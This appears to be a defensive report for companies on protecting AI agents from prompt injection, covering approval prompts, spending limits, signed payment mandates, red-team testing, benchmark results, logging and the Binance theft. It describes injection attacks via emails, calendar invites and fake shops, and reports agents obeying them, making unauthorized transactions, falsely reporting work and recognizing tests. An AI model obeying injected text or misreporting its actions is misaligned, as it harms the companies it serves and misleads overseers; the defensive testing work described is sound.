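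Sandboxes make it practical to require human approval only for selected actions. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84 percent. The same reduction would cut 200 prompts a day to 32, which would take 16 minutes to review at 30 seconds each.

The approver also has to see what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 105 of 290 reports of problems with agents to user review. In 80 of them, users had let actions run without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a command that starts a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits everything in the script. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products show only a raw command on a single line.

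People seem to engage more when they have something meaningful to judge. Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests, although they may have rejected many plans for reasons unrelated to security. The agent may still read an attacker's text after the user approves a plan, so the program around the agent should ask for approval again if the agent departs from the plan.

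For a payment, the approval prompt should show the payee, the account number, the amount, where the request came from, and whether the company can get the money back. It should also point out anything unusual, such as an account the company has never paid. An ordinary program should take these facts from the company's records, because a deceived agent writing the summary may describe a criminal's account as a routine update.

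Each approval should cover one action. NVIDIA warns that an attacker can exploit a permission the user once gave for a legitimate purpose. But Anthropic found that 62 percent of Claude Code users had bypassed the permission checks or told the product to stop asking about commands, so requiring approval for each action is realistic only if requests are rare.

#### Letting another model approve

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. In this mode, a second AI system approves or blocks actions. The second system stopped 89 percent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and it did not get worse in long sessions.

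That is much better than the testers' 13.6 percent, but it still let through about one dangerous command in nine. Anthropic also commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test prompt injections, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. Fewer than 0.1 percent succeeded even with the permission checks off, so this test is little help in judging what the second system adds. The Friendly Fire attack got past automated approval in July. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. A company can use automated approval for routine commands inside a sandbox and have employees review only the few actions on its list.

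### Limits on money

A spending cap works even if both the agent and the approver have been fooled, provided that the bank or the payment program enforces it. If a company limits each payment to $5,000 and allows 20 payments a day, it can lose at most $100,000 a day:

maximum loss = cap per payment × payments per day × days until someone stops it

If the fraud starts on a Friday evening and nobody checks the payments until Monday, the loss could reach $300,000. The limit on the number of payments matters as much as the cap, because without it a criminal can split a large sum into many small payments.

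Companies should base these limits on what the agent normally spends. Suppose the agent makes six payments on a typical day, totaling $12,000. A daily limit of $15,000 would rarely block routine payments, and it would reduce the maximum daily loss by 85 percent. A clerk can handle exceptions, such as the $40,000 monthly payment to a large supplier.

A list of approved payees limits the agent to paying accounts that the company has already checked, so a criminal has to get a new account onto the list. A delay of perhaps three days before the first payment to a new account makes this harder, but only if somebody uses the time to check. The company might also tell the supplier's existing contact about the change.

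The check should use a channel that the person making the request doesn't control. If an email announces new bank details, a clerk should phone the supplier on a number that was on file before the email arrived. Confirming by email doesn't work if a criminal has taken over the supplier's mailbox. The agent must not be able to complete the check itself, so the company must not send a confirmation code to an inbox the agent can read.

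A list of approved payees works well when an agent buys from regular suppliers, but not when it shops around. In that case, the company can use a payment card with a low limit and accept that it may lose that amount. None of these measures prevents an approved supplier from sending defective goods.

### Signed payment mandates

When an agent shops by itself, the seller and the bank can't easily tell what its user agreed to. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses this with digitally signed records called mandates. *Agents of Commerce* describes three mandates in the first version, but the current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two. The checkout mandate records what the agent may buy, and the merchant verifies it. The payment mandate records the permission to pay, and the companies that handle the payment verify it.

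Suppose an employee wants ten headsets for no more than $600 by Friday. If the employee is present for the purchase, it works like this:

1. The agent chooses the headsets, and the merchant signs a description of the order.
2. The employee sees the final order on a trusted screen and signs both mandates. A hash, which is a code calculated from the exact contents of the order, ties them to this purchase.
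3. The merchant and the payment companies check the signatures and the hash. If anyone has changed an item or the price, the hash no longer matches and the purchase fails.

If the employee will be away, they sign the limits in advance, such as ten headsets for no more than $600 by Friday. The agent later signs the specific order with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies check that the order is within the employee's limits. AP2 recommends that this permission expire as soon as the task allows.

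AP2 treats the agent as a possible attacker, so the trusted screen and all the checks must use ordinary code instead of a language model. If a web page persuades the agent to spend $900 or to buy gift cards, the order fails the check because it breaks the employee's limits.

A fake shop that offers ten headsets for $550 and never delivers them would pass the checks, because the order is within the limits and every signature is genuine. The mandates would not protect an employee who believes a false claim and signs. They also depend on how well the agent understood the request, since it drafts them for the employee to sign, and AP2 does not cover how the agent works out what the user wants. If the agent writes the wrong limit, an employee who signs without reading could authorize $6,000 instead of $600.

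AP2 forbids an agent to use the same advance permission for several purchases, but it addresses this rule to the agent, which may have been fooled. The company should ask its payment provider whether it also refuses a second use.

After each purchase, the merchant and the payment companies issue signed receipts. Together with the mandates, these provide evidence of what the employee authorized and what each party saw. AP2 leaves others to decide how to settle disputes, and in the fake shop case the record would show that the employee had agreed to the purchase. AP2 allows new kinds of limits in a mandate, so a company could reduce the risk from fake shops by restricting purchases to merchants it has approved.

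## Testing how easily an agent is fooled

A company that sets up payment limits, a sandbox and approval prompts can still misconfigure one of them. It should therefore attack its own agent before release, in a copy of its systems where mistakes do no real damage. The test should measure how often text from outsiders gets the agent to attempt something harmful, and whether the surrounding software stops it.

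### Running a test before release

The inventory of access shows which harms to test. For the invoice agent, the worst is a changed bank account, followed perhaps by a leak of supplier records. Each harm needs its own attack success rate, because an overall average like CAISI's can hide a high rate for the most serious harm.

The testers then build a replica of the mailbox, the supplier file and the purchasing system, and fill it with invented suppliers and orders. The payment tool records requests but has no connection to a bank, the credentials give no access to real systems, and the network blocks all contact with the company's own. Everything else should match the planned deployment, including the model version, the standing instructions, the permissions and the approval prompts.

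The replica should also look like a working office, because models sometimes recognize that they are being tested and may behave differently. Three suppliers called "Test Company", for example, would make the test easy to recognize. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the developer's description of the model's tests and risks, lists the model's awareness of being tested among the limitations of its results.

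Each scenario combines an ordinary task with one harm and places the attacker's text where a real outsider could put it. Some of these texts should contain injected instructions, and others only a false claim, such as that a supplier has changed banks. The tests also need genuine requests that look similar, because real suppliers do change banks and an agent that treats every such request as fraud isn't much use.

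#### Judging the result

A short program should compare the supplier file and the payment records before and after the run to decide whether an attack succeeded. A data leak may leave both unchanged, so the program also has to check outgoing messages and network connections.

An agent's own report is not reliable enough to show whether it was fooled. In 1Password's benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 submitted a password to a fake login page and then correctly explained the trick. A judge who read only the explanation might have counted it as a success. Agents also misreport ordinary work. OpenAI gave its models coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports, for example about actions they had not completed. GPT-5.6 Sol made such reports four times as often as the newer GPT-6 Astra.

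A checking program can have gaps too, and models can cheat in tests of agents, as a CAISI write-up describes. Somebody should therefore read a sample of the full logs, including those of runs that the agent passed.

Testers should confirm that the agent is able to perform the harmful action. The benchmark AgentDojo does this by giving the agent the attacker's task as if it were the user's request, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains. Suppose the invoice agent can't change a bank account even when an employee asks it to, because it can't fill in the form correctly. An attack success rate of zero would then not show that the agent resists fraud, and a more capable model might be able to fill in the form. If the attempt fails because the agent lacks permission, the protection has worked, and testers should record that as the reason.

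The testers also run the ordinary tasks without any attack, since an agent that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. *StepGuard* (2026), which places a second model between an agent and its tools to check each call, reports both attack success and completed tasks. Suppose a similar check lowers the invoice agent's attack success rate from 8 to 2 percent of scenarios, but also lowers the share of invoices the agent processes correctly from 95 to 70 percent. The company might do better to remove one of the agent's permissions instead of adding the check.

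#### Testing the protections without a deception

The tester can also skip the deception and act as an agent that has already been fooled. The tester uses the agent's credential to ask the payment program to pay an account that isn't on file. If the program rejects the request, it will also reject the same request from a model that has been fooled by an email. This test takes a few minutes and doesn't depend on anyone's skill at writing attacks.

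Ordinary code normally gives the same answer to the same request, so a few dozen tests that cover every rule can be enough. A language model's answers vary, so testing one takes many more attempts.

After repairing an agent that failed a test, a company should repeat the test with scenarios that the people making the repair have not seen. Otherwise, they may fix only the examples they have seen. OpenAI takes a similar precaution when it tests jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to break its safety rules. Half of the prompts in its fixed tests come from an attacking model that OpenAI did not use in training.

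### How many attempts are enough

An attack with a 1 percent chance of success may sound like a small danger. But if an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent:

1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Testers have the opposite problem, since they may see no successful attack and wonder how much that proves. Suppose that 300 independent attempts all fail. If the true success rate were *p*, the chance of this clean result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The usual 95 percent upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

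(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The true rate could therefore still be about 1 percent. Testers can quickly estimate this figure by dividing 3 by the number of clean attempts.

A company whose agent resisted all 300 test attacks still can't rule out, at 95 percent confidence, a 63 percent chance that at least one of 100 fraudulent emails would fool it. To show with the same confidence that this chance is below 5 percent, the company would need more than 5,800 test attacks without a single success. An automated test in a replica can run that many, but for an agent that moves money, it is usually cheaper to have the payment program check the account number.

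#### When attempts are not independent

Both calculations assume that each attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of the others. Real attempts often break this assumption. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6 percent. If the attempts had been independent, it would have passed 78.6 percent after eight attempts.

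The likely reason is that some situations are much easier to exploit than others. Suppose an attack works half the time on 2 tasks out of 100 and never on the other 98. The average success rate is again 1 percent per attempt, but after 100 attempts on every task, the attack will have succeeded on only 2 of them, rather than the 63 expected if all tasks were equally vulnerable. If a company's agent does one of those two tasks, however, an attacker has a 75 percent chance of succeeding within two attempts.

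Attackers can also learn from failure, as Guardio did with its fake pet shop, so later attempts can be more dangerous than earlier ones. A test that repeats the same text will not measure this risk.

A clean result is weaker evidence than it looks if the attempts are similar. If testers run ten emails 30 times each, the 300 runs give good evidence about those ten emails but very little about any others. Repeating an email adds almost nothing if the model runs at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely next token. Even 300 different emails are evidence only about the kinds of attack the testers thought of.

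### The main public tests

Many tests of office agents build on *AgentDojo* (2024), which combines 97 realistic user tasks with attacks to make 629 security test cases. In a typical case, the user asks for a summary of unread emails, and one of the emails contains an instruction to send the user's calendar to an outsider. Code then checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as sending an email or transferring money. Later versions have more than 900 combinations of tasks and attacks.

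The benchmark uses relatively simple attacks, and its developers expected others to add stronger ones. It also leaves out agents that process images. The original attacks have since become too weak to be a good test of leading models.

CAISI used AgentDojo for its hijacking tests of January 2025, and added harms such as running malicious code and sending phishing emails. Its most important result was that better attacks greatly raised the success rate against the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack included in the benchmark succeeded in 11 percent of cases, while the best new attack developed by a red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) succeeded in 81 percent. The lower figure therefore mostly reflected how weak the old attacks were. CAISI has also evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and reported that they were more vulnerable to hijacking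 than leading American models.

#### Public competitions

Competitions with prize money can get many people to make that effort. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a large early one, on Gray Swan's platform. Participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents, and more than 60,000 of them caused the agent to break its rules. Sometimes the attacker was the user, as when one got an assistant to look up and disclose another patient's medical records. Attacks by users matter most to companies whose agents serve the public.

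Gray Swan's later competition concentrated on indirect injection. Its two main waves covered 37 kinds of harmful behavior, according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). The organizers hid the models' names and changed their order for each participant so that people wouldn't all attack the same famous model. They also switched off extended thinking on 10 of the 13 models to make the comparison fairer, so the results may not apply to companies that run any of those 10 models with thinking switched on.

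An "attempt" in that competition was a single interaction with a model, and no automated judge scored these interactions. Participants could use attempts to practise, and counting these practice attempts lowers the success rate. The published success rate is therefore lower than it would be for skilled attackers who send only attacks they have rehearsed.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a smaller competition on AgentDojo tasks, with 10 models and five defenses. The shortest successful attack on each challenge won $200, but another participant could take the prize by finding a shorter one. The overall winner received $8,000. An attack counted only if the agent also completed the user's task, which is a stricter standard than the paper used for its automated attacks. This standard suits tests of attackers who want to go unnoticed. It would be wrong for a test of payments, because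 a company loses the money whether or not the agent finishes the user's task.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists six rounds of Gray Swan's indirect injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026. Gray Swan built the contest with both CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, and with developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Participants try to cause harm that the victim can't undo, such as stolen or destroyed data, a compromised system, or an unintended payment.

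### Results for recent models

Developers now replay attacks from these contests against their new models. OpenAI used 1,810 of them, from the first-quarter and April 2026 rounds, to test GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic also reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark, and The Decoder summarized them when Claude Opus 5 came out in July. OpenAI also runs its own test with attacks written by GPT-Red, a model it trained to find prompt injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives GPT-5.6 Sol's result on that test.

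| Model | Test | What the rate counts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own | Share of attempts | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own | Share of attempts | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | At least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | At least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | At least one success in 15 attempts | 5.5% |
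| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan | At least one success in 15 attempts | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan | At least one success in 15 attempts | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | At least one success in 15 attempts | 2.0% |

GPT-6 Astra's two results differ by a factor of 40. Part of the difference comes from the number of attempts, but 15 independent attempts at 0.21 percent would give only about 3 percent. The rest must come from the attacks and the scenarios. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, so Astra is best prepared for GPT-Red's attacks. Astra's improvement over Sol is also much larger on OpenAI's test (about 18-fold) than on Gray Swan's (about threefold). Gray Swan's test is therefore the better guide to what an outside attacker could do.

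Comparing Opus 5 with Astra would be fair only if both developers had used the same attacks, tools and safeguards, so the table doesn't prove that Opus 5 is four times as safe. Small gaps are even weaker evidence. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the 0.2 points between them may be chance.

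An attack success rate can mean very different things depending on how it counts repeated attempts. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, found in Anthropic's system card that attacks on coding agents succeeded at a rate of 0.41 percent against Fable 5, down from 2.09 percent against Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41 percent is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the model is very hard to fool. If it is the share of all attempts that worked, an attacker with 200 independent tries would have a 56 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A buyer should ask the vendor which share the figure measures.

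An agent's tools affect how easily it is fooled as much as its model does. In tests reported by VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded by the 200th attempt in 78.6 percent of cases without safeguards and still in 57.1 percent with them. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) compares 13 models on two attack surfaces (the points at which an attacker can influence an agent), because a ranking from one may not hold on the other.

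OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer versions of these models. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on November 9, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on November 17. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that the new Claude system card has a section on prompt injection in agents. The rates in the table are for the earlier versions, and a company should not assume they apply to the new ones.

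There is less public evidence on Google's Gemini 4. PromptArmor tested leading models on long business tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. In *FrontierBreach*, the company describes this as the only known benchmark in which an attack has succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon, one version of the model. If so, Gemini resisted the shorter tests but failed on a longer, more realistic one. PromptArmor sells AI security services and so benefits from that conclusion, but it judges success with code rather than another model's opinion.

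### What has improved since 2025

In early 2025, attacks like CAISI's worked most of the time, and Google's models had similar problems. Such attacks now usually fail. Google tests its models with attacks that software improves automatically, and Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* explains that weak attacks reveal little about how vulnerable a system is. The attacker doesn't know what the user and the agent have discussed, so an attack has to work across many conversations.

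SecurityWeek reported that one such automated attack, in an email scenario, succeeded 99.8 percent of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6 percent against Gemini 2.5. Google DeepMind (2025) had trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of successful injections and found no significant loss of performance on normal tasks. A company still couldn't have safely let Gemini 2.5 read emails from strangers without other protection. By 2026, attacks on the best models succeeded only a few percent of the time even after 15 attempts, though on a different test.

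Comparisons within a single test are more convincing, and they show the same trend. The Gray Swan rate fell by more than two-thirds between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and by almost two-thirds between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. OpenAI has dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models get nearly perfect scores on them.

Anthropic also reported that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and The Decoder suggested in its headline that the model might have solved prompt injection in browsers. But with 129 independent scenarios, the true success rate of attacks could be up to about 2.3 percent. In August, the month after Opus 5's release, Zenity Labs demonstrated an attack on Claude's browser extension, although it may have been running an older model.

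Some of the improvement may also be specific to the attacks in these tests. The Gray Swan attacks that OpenAI used came from rounds held months before Astra's release, so they targeted older models. A contestant attacking Astra directly could adjust an attack until it worked, as CAISI's red team did. Developers help organize the contests and may train on what they learn, which is good for security but makes old attacks less useful as a test.

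### What the tests leave out

In most injection tests, the attacker's text appears once, the agent either follows it or doesn't, and the run ends. *The Long Con on the Web* shows how much such tests can miss. In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resisted every AgentDojo attack but usually took the harmful action after a website had first helped it.

Newer benchmarks are closer to real work. AgentDyn, which *StepGuard* uses alongside AgentDojo, has longer tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. Some of its outside content contains instructions that the agent ought to follow, so a model can't pass by ignoring everything that strangers write. This makes it a better test of the invoice agent's job, since an invoice is a request from an outsider. But longer tasks don't necessarily test whether an agent can resist a deception that builds up over several contacts.

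Injection tests also don't measure the harm an agent can cause without an attacker. OpenAI tests this separately by putting its models in realistic workplace applications with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Every task has a safe solution. With OpenAI's standard policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, GPT-6 Astra caused an unintended outcome in 3.0 percent of cases, compared with 8.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra made unauthorized transactions in 4.3 percent of the cases that tested for them.

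The confirmation policy cut the older model's rate of unauthorized transactions from 38.0 percent to 7.4 percent. It did not reduce Astra's rate of leaking data, which was 4.3 percent without the policy and 4.5 percent with it, probably because an agent that doesn't realize it is disclosing something has no reason to ask for confirmation. OpenAI made the tasks difficult on purpose, so these are not the rates to expect in an ordinary office.

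No developer can test a customer's own tools, so a system card can't show whether the customer's purchasing system has a single permission for the whole supplier record, or whether another agent can edit that record on request. Gray Swan's latest contest, a three-week bug bounty that Reflection is sponsoring with other developers, partly addresses this because participants attack finished agent products, including the software around the model. But these are general products, without any one company's suppliers, rules and permissions.

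A company therefore has to build the long test itself. For the invoice agent, the testers could invent a supplier that sends several correct invoices over a simulated two months, answers questions politely, and then emails to announce a new bank account. The agent should keep its memory between sessions, as it would in real use, and the simulated clerk should receive the same approval requests as a real one. The testers then repeat the test without the earlier invoices. If the agent changes the account only for the familiar supplier, a test that used a single email would have missed the weakness.

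## Detecting a manipulated agent and recovering

Testing can't prove that an agent will never be fooled, so a company also needs a way to notice when it happens. Security software commonly looks for logins from strange places, repeated wrong passwords or unfamiliar programs. A fooled invoice agent shows none of these signs, because it uses its own valid credential on its usual machine and stays within its permissions. If it changes a supplier's account number, the purchasing system records an ordinary update by an authorized user.

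Unusual behavior is also harder to spot in agents than in staff. A clerk who opens 500 supplier records in an hour stands out, but an agent may do the same whenever somebody asks for a report. Agents work so fast that the damage may be complete before anyone reads the first alert.

The attacker's text may be gone by the time somebody investigates. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched for injected instructions on web pages, mostly in an archive from October 2025. When they visited the live pages in January 2026, 34 percent of the instructions placed in the pages' ordinary content had disappeared. Attackers can also have the agent remove the text. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* (2026) describes a criminal tool that makes calendar invitations telling an agent to delete the instructions after following them.

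### What the logs have to hold

*Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) advises companies to log the sources of the content an agent reads and the tool calls it makes. An investigator also needs to know whose identity the agent used and what people approved. For a changed bank account, the invoice agent's log might contain the following:

| Record | Example | What an investigator can learn |
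|---|---|---|
| Content read | A full copy of the email, with its sender and arrival time | Which outsider's text came before the change |
| Tool calls | A request to change one supplier's account number, and the purchasing system's response | What the agent tried to do and whether it succeeded |
| Identity used | The invoice agent's own token, on its usual machine | Whether the agent acted, or somebody who had stolen its token |
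| Approvals | The clerk's name, the time, and the text of the approval prompt | Whether a person agreed, and what that person saw |

The log should keep the content the agent read, because a web address or subject line is of little use after the text has changed. It should also record the model version, the agent's standing instructions, and what was in its memory when the session began. Without a record of the memory, an investigator can't tell whether the attacker's words arrived during that session or an earlier one.

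The program around the agent should write the log, and anyone with the agent's credential should not be able to use it to change or delete the log. The program should record which token the agent used without copying the token itself, because anyone who read the log could use a copied token. The log will still contain suppliers' emails and account numbers, so only a few people should be able to read it.

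Companies often delete logs after a fixed period to save money or protect privacy. The attack on Binance began in June 2026, and the theft took place on October 29. A company that kept its logs for 90 days would have deleted the June entries before the theft.

### Which patterns deserve an alarm

An alarm that looks accurate can be useless if attacks are rare. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 emails a month and one of them fools it. A detector catches 90 percent of successful attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of normal emails. The share of its alarms that are real is:

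(0.9 × 1) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.01 × 9,999) ≈ 0.009

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. Staff who check about 100 false alarms a month will probably start to dismiss alarms, as people do with approval prompts. Alarms are better reserved for events that almost never happen in normal work.

A refused request is one of the best signals that an agent has been manipulated. If the company has removed the invoice agent's permission to change bank details, the agent has no good reason to try. An attempt soon after the agent reads a supplier's email deserves immediate attention even though it failed, because the attacker may try another route. A company can create more such signals by planting a fake supplier record or a credential that no genuine task requires.

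The use of an agent's credential on an unknown machine, as in the AgentCorruption attack, is equally suspicious. A company knows where its agents run, so an ordinary program can check for this.

Underhill suggests watching for unexpected file access and outgoing connections, particularly after an agent has processed outside content. How useful this is depends on the agent's job. A research agent visits new websites all day, so a new address is little cause for concern, though its first attempt to upload a file might be. The invoice agent contacts only a few internal systems, so any new destination is worth checking.

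Changes to an agent's instructions, settings or approval rules should also raise an alarm. Some changes will be legitimate, and the employee who made them can confirm this. For agents that serve the public, simple counts of an agent's actions can reveal abuse that looks normal in each individual case, such as the improper password resets at Instagram.

None of these alarms would reliably catch a payment to a fake shop, so someone should compare payments with deliveries every week or so and ask suppliers to report missing payments promptly.

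The company should decide in advance which alarms pause the agent automatically. Pausing the invoice agent for an hour causes almost no disruption, since most suppliers can wait, but pausing a customer service agent is more disruptive. Underhill also recommends including prompt injection in incident response exercises. A useful measure is the time from a harmless test attack until the agent's credential stops working.

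### What criminals have been seen doing

Proofpoint, a security company, monitors closed forums where criminals trade tools. In July 2026 it reported that sellers were advertising programs that hide instructions for AI agents in emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. Subscriptions started at about $150 a month. An invitation can appear in a calendar before the recipient accepts it, so an agent that summarizes the calendar may read the instructions without the user doing anything.

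Proofpoint described these tools as experimental and had not seen criminals use hidden-text emails regularly or on a large scale. It suspects most attackers have little reason to change their methods because fooling people still works so well.

#### Instructions on the public web

Two surveys searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for injected instructions. In April 2026 Google reported finding mostly pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and messages meant to keep AI systems away. It found only a few crude attempts to steal data. The number of malicious injections rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no totals, so the increase could be very few pages.

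Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses in the archive and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Two other search services brought the total to 15,387. Many injections were meant to make AI systems produce nonsense, and others were meant to stop them from reusing personal information or copyrighted text. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or an agent's own instructions, and 157 were meant to make an agent run harmful commands, such as deleting a database.

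To test whether the injections worked, the researchers asked 13 models to summarize 100 pages containing them, with each page presented in four formats. The models obeyed the injected text in 81 of 5,200 trials (1.6 percent). Closed commercial models obeyed in 5 of 800 (0.6 percent). These rates are somewhat too low, because about one trial in eight produced no usable answer, mainly when the page was too long for the model. In six cases, a model recognized the injection and obeyed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

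Neither survey identified any real victims, but neither was designed to find any. The surveys counted instructions on pages, not visits by agents, and the models in the experiment had no tools that could do harm. Common Crawl also leaves out email and most social media, so the surveys don't measure how often criminals send injections to a company's accounts mailbox.

#### Live attacks without confirmed victims

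Some criminals have gone beyond experiments. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (2026) describes a scam page selling military glasses, with hidden text meant to trick AI ad reviewers into approving it. Unit 42 writes that attackers are already using such injections, but it knew of no confirmed case of one fooling an ad-checking system in real use.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes two more live campaigns. In one, fake software documentation told coding agents to buy a $3 license to fix an error. Zscaler, which also sells security products, built an agent with a simulated payment tool and no spending limit, and tested 26 models in it. Four paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the other campaign, a website impersonated DeBank, a cryptocurrency service. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each judged the site legitimate in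 one of the test scenarios, but no model did so when Zscaler also supplied the official site for comparison.

Zscaler's claim that its results demonstrate "measurable real-world impact" is too strong, because the payments happened in a sandbox with no real money. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but for larger amounts than the website requested. Zscaler thinks they may have come from earlier scams. The website also showed its payment options to human visitors, so even a matching payment would not have proved that an agent was fooled.

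Criminals also offer harmful tools directly to agent users. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security company ESET has seen a big rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets in open-source repositories. A company that installs a malicious toolset has a malware problem even if its model never follows instructions in an outsider's text.

The lack of confirmed victims fits Proofpoint's view that criminals are still doing well enough by deceiving people. But successful attacks may also go unnoticed, because a manipulated agent's work looks much like normal work. It isn't possible to tell from the public evidence how much each explanation contributes, and companies without adequate logs couldn't supply better evidence.

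### The Binance theft

The theft of about $6.34 billion from Binance is a useful case for studying detection because it took the attackers almost five months, and there were several chances to stop them. The public account comes mainly from Binance's own initial report. Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) notes that the investigation is continuing and that the findings have not yet been independently reviewed.

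#### June: a tampered developer tool

An engineer on the team that develops the wallets holding Binance's cryptocurrency wanted to install an AI coding tool. The engineer clicked a malicious advertisement and instead downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that developers use to install other software (Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were*). The engineer would not have needed the advertisement if Binance had provided an internal library of checked software.

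Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. But the attackers had already learned what the engineer worked on and with whom, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). A company can't revoke that knowledge, but it can warn the engineer's colleagues that attackers may know who they are, and monitor their computers more closely for some months.

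#### September: a fake job interview

The next engineer they targeted was looking for a new job. Someone posing as a project director contacted the engineer through a recruitment platform, and several rounds of interviews followed, including a video call with a supposed chief executive. The engineer then downloaded a coding test that contained malware. Landymore reports that the malware replaced a genuine development tool with a version that could communicate with the attackers and run their commands.

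Binance might have detected the altered tool by comparing it with the publisher's version or by noticing its connections to an unfamiliar server. The fake interview was harder to detect. Ori Segal, the security executive who recommended disposable virtual machines, told The Jerusalem Post that anyone who offers a reliable way to recognize a fake interview is guessing.

Segal also pointed out that an employee who becomes suspicious has a reason to stay quiet, because reporting the problem means admitting to a job search on a company laptop. Segal had no information that this happened at Binance. Companies can remedy this by promising in advance not to punish employees who report such a mistake. This takes very little effort, and an early report could have given Binance weeks to replace the computer.

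#### October 20: the internal AI tool

On October 20 the attackers used the infected computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two wallet developers' systems. This was probably the clearest chance to detect them. A request from one engineer's computer that changes something on two colleagues' computers should be rare, whether or not it passes through an AI tool. A log of the tool's requests could have shown who made them, from which computer, and what they affected.

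Binance could also have prevented this step by limiting the tool's reach. If the tool needed to act on other people's computers at all, it could have asked their owners for approval. The intruders would then have needed to deceive two more people.

According to public accounts, the intruders already controlled an employee's computer and used the AI tool from there. Nothing in those accounts shows that the tool was deceived. If it accepted the employee's requests, the intruders might not have needed to trick it. They may also have used prompt injection, but the accounts don't mention it or explain exactly what the tool did. Makhana Mornings adds that Binance's report does not establish that an AI planned or carried out the theft on its own.

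Segal argues that none of the other steps required AI. The attackers relied on tampered software, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials, and an unnecessarily broad permission to deploy software. Segal's account fits the published timeline better than Landymore's headline, which blames the theft on employees who were "vibe coding" (having AI write their software). The engineer in the June incident wanted an AI coding tool, but the malware came from the tampered copy of Homebrew.

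The repair depends on whether the attacker used prompt injection or posed as an employee. A better defense against prompt injection would not stop an intruder who sends the agent ordinary requests from an employee's account. Tighter permissions would limit the damage in both cases.

#### October 29: the withdrawals

The attackers reached the wallet developers' systems nine days before they stole the money. On October 29 they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transactions from Binance's wallets. Within four minutes, they had taken 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets. They then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies, and the withdrawals continued for nearly four hours, according to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026).

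No person could have been expected to stop the transfers in the first four minutes. A separate program that capped hourly withdrawals from each wallet might have stopped them, provided that the stolen credentials couldn't be used to change the cap. Requiring a second person to approve any new code that can reach the signing service could have stopped the script from running.

The failure to stop the withdrawals in the remaining hours is harder to excuse. Losses averaged about $26 million a minute over the four hours, although the published accounts don't show how they were spread. An automatic halt after the first abnormal withdrawals could have saved a very large sum, even if it took ten minutes.

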